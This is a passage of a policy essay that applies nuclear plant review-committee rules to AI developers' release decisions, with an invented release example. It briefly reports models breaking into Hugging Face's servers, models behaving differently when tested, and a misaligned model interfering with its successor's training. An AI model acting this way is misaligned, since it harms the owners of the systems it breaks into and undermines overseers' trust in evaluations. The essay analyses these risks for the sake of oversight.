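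Other critics distrust the motives behind the plan or its effects on existing law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it covers, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic has also asked for a federal law to override state laws on the safety matters it covers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked earlier draft bill from the company not clearly better than no law, because it would have displaced so much state law. If a federal law brought in evaluators but ended the Illinois audits, it would replace one outside check with another.

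Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought that some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

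## Applying the nuclear design to an AI release decision

An AI developer could adopt most of the rules for nuclear review bodies without a new law. Nine of those rules are worth comparing with what developers already do.

### Which decisions go to review

Nuclear plants used a fixed list of subjects to decide which proposals went to the onsite committee, but this left neglect unexamined, as when Davis-Besse postponed its access openings at least 11 times. An AI developer's list could cover the start of a large training run, a model's first use by staff, every release, and any decision to weaken or postpone a safeguard. Anthropic comes closest to this, because its Risk Reports must look back at internal deployments since the previous report and at any goals the company missed in its published plan for better safeguards. But these reports can come months after a decision, when reviewers can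 only comment on it.

The written screening test in 10 CFR 50.59 spared busy managers from reviewing minor changes, but if a screener wrongly let a change through, nobody more senior was likely to notice. An AI developer could similarly answer a short set of written questions about every new model, update or altered safeguard. OpenAI has a similar process, in which it may run lighter tests on an updated model to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a revised safety report. Its Frontier Governance Framework does not list the screening questions or require anyone to check a sample of the answers.

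### Who does the reviewing

Loose quorum rules let South Texas hold a valid committee meeting with only two of its six regular members. A developer could require most regular members to attend, along with a specialist in the risk under discussion. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework sets a quorum. The lack of one matters less at Anthropic, where two named people make the decision.

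Constellation's cap prevented line managers from making up a majority of its offsite board's quorum, but it did not limit head-office staff who depended on the same income. At an AI developer, the equivalent of a line manager is someone responsible for building, launching or selling the model. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a team of internal safety leaders, so it may include few such people, but the company's governance framework does not cap their share. Anthropic's policy has no cap either, and one of its two decision-makers is the chief executive, who is responsible for the whole business.

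Outside members brought experience from other plants to nuclear review boards, but they often shared the managers' assumptions. An AI developer's board would need outsiders who vote on the board's advice before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic each partly meet this need, but OpenAI's board committee oversees the review instead of taking part in it, and Anthropic's Trust normally only receives the finished report. Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" also ask outside experts to help the Safety Advisory Group, but does not have to.

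### Disagreement, full-time reviewers and evidence

FitzPatrick's committee had to tell senior executives within 24 hours if the plant manager overruled it, but the work could go ahead in the meantime, and the rule did not apply when a single member was outvoted. A developer could apply the same deadline to any reviewer's written dissent. Anthropic sends colleagues' criticism of a Risk Report to its board and Trust, but only after the decision, and its policy does not require anyone to answer the critics before the decision is made.

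Full-time safety engineers at nuclear plants had time to find problems that weren't on any agenda, but companies could easily dissolve their groups. An AI developer could employ a few engineers to study training runs, failed safeguards and incidents at other companies, with no duty to approve releases. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, does some of this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. Whichever account is right, OpenAI did not need outside approval to reorganise the team.

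Davis-Besse's auditors praised the cleaning of a reactor head they had not seen, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers direct access to evidence. For an AI release, reviewers would read complete test transcripts and monitoring logs and talk privately with staff. Anthropic has given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk team has. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a more limited program with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

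OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them without having been approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

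The restriction on conversations is serious. At Davis-Besse, somebody apparently raised a concern about the cleaning, but it was lost in the official channel. An assessor who can talk freely only to approved staff could easily miss a similar warning. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can at least judge how much the assessors could have seen.

### Permission to weaken the rules

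Even after nuclear companies moved their committee rules out of the licence, they generally needed the NRC's approval to reduce a commitment, and the NRC's questions could improve the terms. An AI developer would need an outside body with the same power over its safety framework, and none of the three developers has given anyone that power. At Anthropic, the board of directors approves changes and only has to consult the Trust. When OpenAI makes important changes to its governance framework, it presents them to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days.

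Both companies have used this freedom. Fortune (2025) reported that, under an April 2025 update, OpenAI could release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse. That is plausible, but a nuclear company would normally have had to persuade the NRC before doubling an interval in its quality assurance program.

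Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Of the nine nuclear features, AI developers most clearly lack outside approval. Outside approval also protects the other eight, because a company that alone can rewrite its rules can drop a quorum or a dissent procedure as soon as either becomes inconvenient.

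### Proposals for AI review boards and internal audit

Much of the research that applies nuclear history to AI concerns weapons and diplomacy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Plant review committees would belong in the last group.

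*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares several industries and finds nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because of the possible scale of an accident and the need to assign liability in advance. It suggests that AI developers borrow the safety case, and that the rules should reward engagement with new risks over superficial compliance with fixed procedures. The example of the nuclear committees supports this advice, since a committee could meet every rule on attendance and minutes without asking a useful question.

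*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes a bolder proposal, in which reviewers would have the final decision. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what the systems may do. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and would not help manage the risks it measured.

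A committee veto would have made it unclear who was responsible for a nuclear plant, because the manager would have had to keep old equipment running if the committee blocked its replacement. An AI developer can more easily keep its existing model on the market while a new one is held back, and a law could make the review board answerable for its refusals. A veto also suits a single national project better than a competitive industry, because a board with authority over only one company could not stop a rival from releasing first.

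Other researchers have proposed internal audit, which most listed companies already know from finance. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, made an early case for a team that would evaluate a developer's risk management and report directly to its board. The proposal uses a common model with three "lines". The first line builds and sells the product and owns its risks. The second line consists of specialists who support and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line, and it tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

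Internal auditors would therefore report to a higher level than Constellation's offsite board did. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in more detail. Auditors could examine the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour. They could also examine the systems around it, such as monitoring and the protection of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and governance, including release decisions and how managers override objections.

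Auditing governance is the cheapest of these, and its findings stay valid longest, but it can miss what a company actually does. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but did not patch known weaknesses before its 2017 data breach.

They prefer the chief auditor to be an employee who can bring in outside specialists. The company could keep its most sensitive material with the internal auditors and let the specialists work from checked answers and structured checklists. This would protect secrets but repeat the mistake of the Davis-Besse auditors. If outsiders cannot see a piece of evidence, an internal auditor who did not help produce it should at least inspect the original.

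An annual audit would also examine most models only after release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so each audit would cover about three. They suggest annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for models and fast-changing safeguards. After an unexpected event, such as a release without the required approvals, auditors could do a limited review in six to eight weeks. Audits don't replace a committee that examines a release beforehand, but auditors could check whether that committee reads the evidence and whether managers respond to the committee.

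Review boards have a less encouraging history in the technology industry. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), an earlier proposal, discusses who should sit on such a board and how its design affects its ability to reduce risk. One of its examples is the ethics board at Axon, which sells equipment to police forces. That board effectively ended in June 2022 after three years, and Axon later announced a replacement that would comment on a limited number of products. A board that a company creates voluntarily can end the same way, whatever its membership rules.

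### An invented release

The company, people and numbers in this example are invented. An AI developer sells a model and has published a risk report on it. The developer now wants to release a stronger model on day 14 and change one of the safeguards. The current filter checks each answer before the customer sees it and blocks help with cyberattacks. It also blocks many harmless requests, so the developer wants to replace it for business customers with a check that reviews their conversations an hour later and suspends offenders.

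The stronger model and the new check clearly affect safety, so the company skips screening and does a full evaluation. On day 1, an engineer from outside the release team answers nine written questions. Eight are adapted from the criteria for nuclear plants in the eCFR. The ninth, from the newer Part 53 rule as reprinted by CustomsMobile, is whether the change would cause "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth". Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection. The company counts any increase of more than a tenth as more than minimal.

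| Would the release... | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|
| cause more than a minimal increase in how often a harm in the last risk report occurs? | Yes. More customers would be able to carry out a cyberattack |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that a safeguard fails? | Yes. The old filter missed 1 percent of test attacks and the new check missed 2 percent |
| make a harm in the last report more than minimally worse? | Yes. The new model can break into larger networks |
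| make the consequences of a failed safeguard more than minimally worse? | Yes, for the same reason |
| create a new type of harm? | No |
| let a safeguard fail with a different result? | Yes. The customer would have the answer before the check ran |
| exceed a limit set in the last report? | No. The model is below the next capability threshold |
| depart from the test methods in the last report? | No |
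| cause more than a minimal decrease in defence in depth? | Yes. One of three layers would act too late to prevent harm |

If any answer is "yes", the AI release goes to an internal committee and then to a board with outside members. At a nuclear plant, one "yes" would send the change to the NRC. The test will nearly always give a "yes" for a substantially stronger model, so it mainly saves time on small updates.

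The committee has nine members and a quorum of six, including at most two alternates. People responsible for building or selling the model must make up less than half of those present, and a specialist in the main risk must attend. On day 6, seven people meet, including one alternate and two product managers. They vote six to one to recommend releasing the model with the new check.

The dissenter, who tests safeguards, argues in a one-page objection that each of the engineer's test attacks consisted of a single request, while a real attacker could spread the work over several conversations that look harmless on their own. Under FitzPatrick's rule, the objection would have gone no further. This developer's rules require any signed dissent to go to the chief executive and the board's chair within 24 hours, and the release has to wait until the chief executive answers it in writing. Both receive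 the objection on day 7.

The board has seven members, four of them from outside the company, and needs five for a quorum, including at least three outsiders. Two outside members have direct access to the test systems. They and the dissenter spend four days running 200 attacks, each split across several conversations. The old filter misses 4 attacks (2 percent), and the new check misses 22 (11 percent).

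Five board members, three of them outsiders, meet on day 13 and vote four to one to advise releasing the model with the old filter. The dissenter, a company executive, argues that customers annoyed by the filter will move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

The chief executive accepts the majority's advice on day 15 and answers the dissent in a two-page decision. The model goes on sale on day 18, four days late. The chief executive could have chosen the new check instead, but only after sending the written reasons to every company director and the outside assessors.

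The outcome depended on the board's access to the test systems. If its members had read only the engineer's evaluation, they would have seen 1 percent against 2 percent and might well have accepted the new check. The dissenter in this invented case was also right, but a mistaken objection would have caused the same delay, less than 4 percent of the 110 days between major releases. Keeping the old filter also means it will go on blocking harmless requests.

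### The missing safety analysis

The engineer in the example compared the new model with the last risk report. A nuclear engineer would use the plant's safety analysis report, which the NRC has examined, and could usually measure whether a pump still delivers the flow the report assumes. AI has no agreed equivalent, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a dangerous threshold.

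Developers have started to write documents that could serve as a baseline for reviewing changes. Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards in line with the description in its latest Risk Report, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy departures. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. A reviewer could use either document to identify what a proposed release would change.

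This reply only partly works. A comparison with the last report can show that a company is removing a layer of protection, as in the example, but it cannot show that the earlier model was safe. No regulator has approved the baseline, and METR disputed much of the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may later bring out more. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which a pump cannot do, so an AI reviewer has to be less confident in good results than a nuclear reviewer.

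### Fast releases and models that nobody can recall

An offsite board that meets twice a year would miss some major releases. But nuclear onsite committees worked much faster and could meet whenever a proposal was urgent. A screening test would also let an AI developer make small updates without a meeting. The pace of releases is therefore a reason to call the board for each major release rather than do without one.

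Gathering the evidence is harder to speed up, as Anthropic found with its three-month tests. A rapid audit of six to eight weeks would take about half the time between major releases. Full-time reviewers could follow a model during training instead of starting their review when the company proposes a launch date, but some late findings will still require a delay.

A nuclear company can shut down its plant and reverse most modifications, but an AI developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can copy them. The developer also cannot restore a safeguard that a user has removed. According to SmarterX, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab has proposed first offering a model through a monitored service, then widening access only when the evidence supports it, with full release of the weights as the final stage.

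Releasing the model in stages would catch some problems while the company could still act on them. The final stage, publishing the weights, would still be irreversible, and users might later find abilities that nobody had noticed. Review bodies can therefore treat publication as a separate decision with a higher standard, such as the agreement of every outside member. Reviewing the decision afterwards, as offsite boards do, would be of little use because the board could at best prevent the next mistake.

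### Risks before release

A release committee may also meet too late, because a model can cause harm before release. At least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers was unreleased, and OpenAI later began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then still in preparation, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

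Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used only by the company's staff could also interfere with the training of its successor. Many of the risks depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

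Onsite committees at nuclear plants reviewed tests and experiments as well as permanent changes. An AI developer could follow this example by requiring a review before a large training run, before staff begin using the model, and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, already describes separate safeguards for those stages, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring during internal use. However, OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only in some cases.

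Reviews at fixed points would still miss abilities that appear partway through a training run. Full-time reviewers with access to the logs could catch many of them. This objection is therefore a reason to change what the committee reviews and when, but not a reason to go without a committee.

### Outsiders with ties to the developers

Tech Policy Press notes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Many of the rest have friends at those companies or might want to work there. METR alone is reviewing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistaken assumption at one small organisation could affect the oversight of two competitors.

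Nuclear boards had the same difficulty, but their members were still useful. A person who has trained large models can recognise a weak test that a complete outsider would accept. A developer can also limit the conflicts. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company. It also describes others as unsuitable, such as those whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

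These rules handle financial conflicts of interest better than shared beliefs. The remedy, as at a nuclear plant, is to reserve some seats for people from other fields, such as a bank's security chief or a biosafety inspector. Some bias will remain, but a board with partly compromised outsiders is better than one with no outsiders, provided the outsiders publish their ties and some members have no career in AI to protect.

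### No operating licence

The hardest objection to answer is that AI developers have no licence. State laws can hold a developer to its published review procedures, but they generally let the developer rewrite those procedures first. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily, and its budget is $15 million, according to Third Way. Third Way proposes requiring a review before release and banning the release of any model that fails.

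Insurance may be another way to discipline developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, in which the industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members. A similar AI insurer could charge a developer more if its committee met without a quorum or its managers ignored dissent.

However, according to the same work, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer pressure in the nuclear industry was stronger because a regulator could act on what the peers knew. An AI insurer could raise its premiums, but a well-funded developer racing its rivals might pay the higher premiums.

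Hatz points out that a historical comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The nuclear committees could remain advisory because the NRC had the authority to regulate the plants. Without a comparable regulator, an AI developer's committee needs more power of its own, such as the right to delay a release until it receives a written answer.

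A developer could also require an outside body's approval before weakening its rules. Anthropic could do this fairly easily by requiring its Trust to approve changes to the policy, instead of only consulting it. But because Anthropic would be granting this power itself, it could later revoke it unless a law or binding agreement prevented that.
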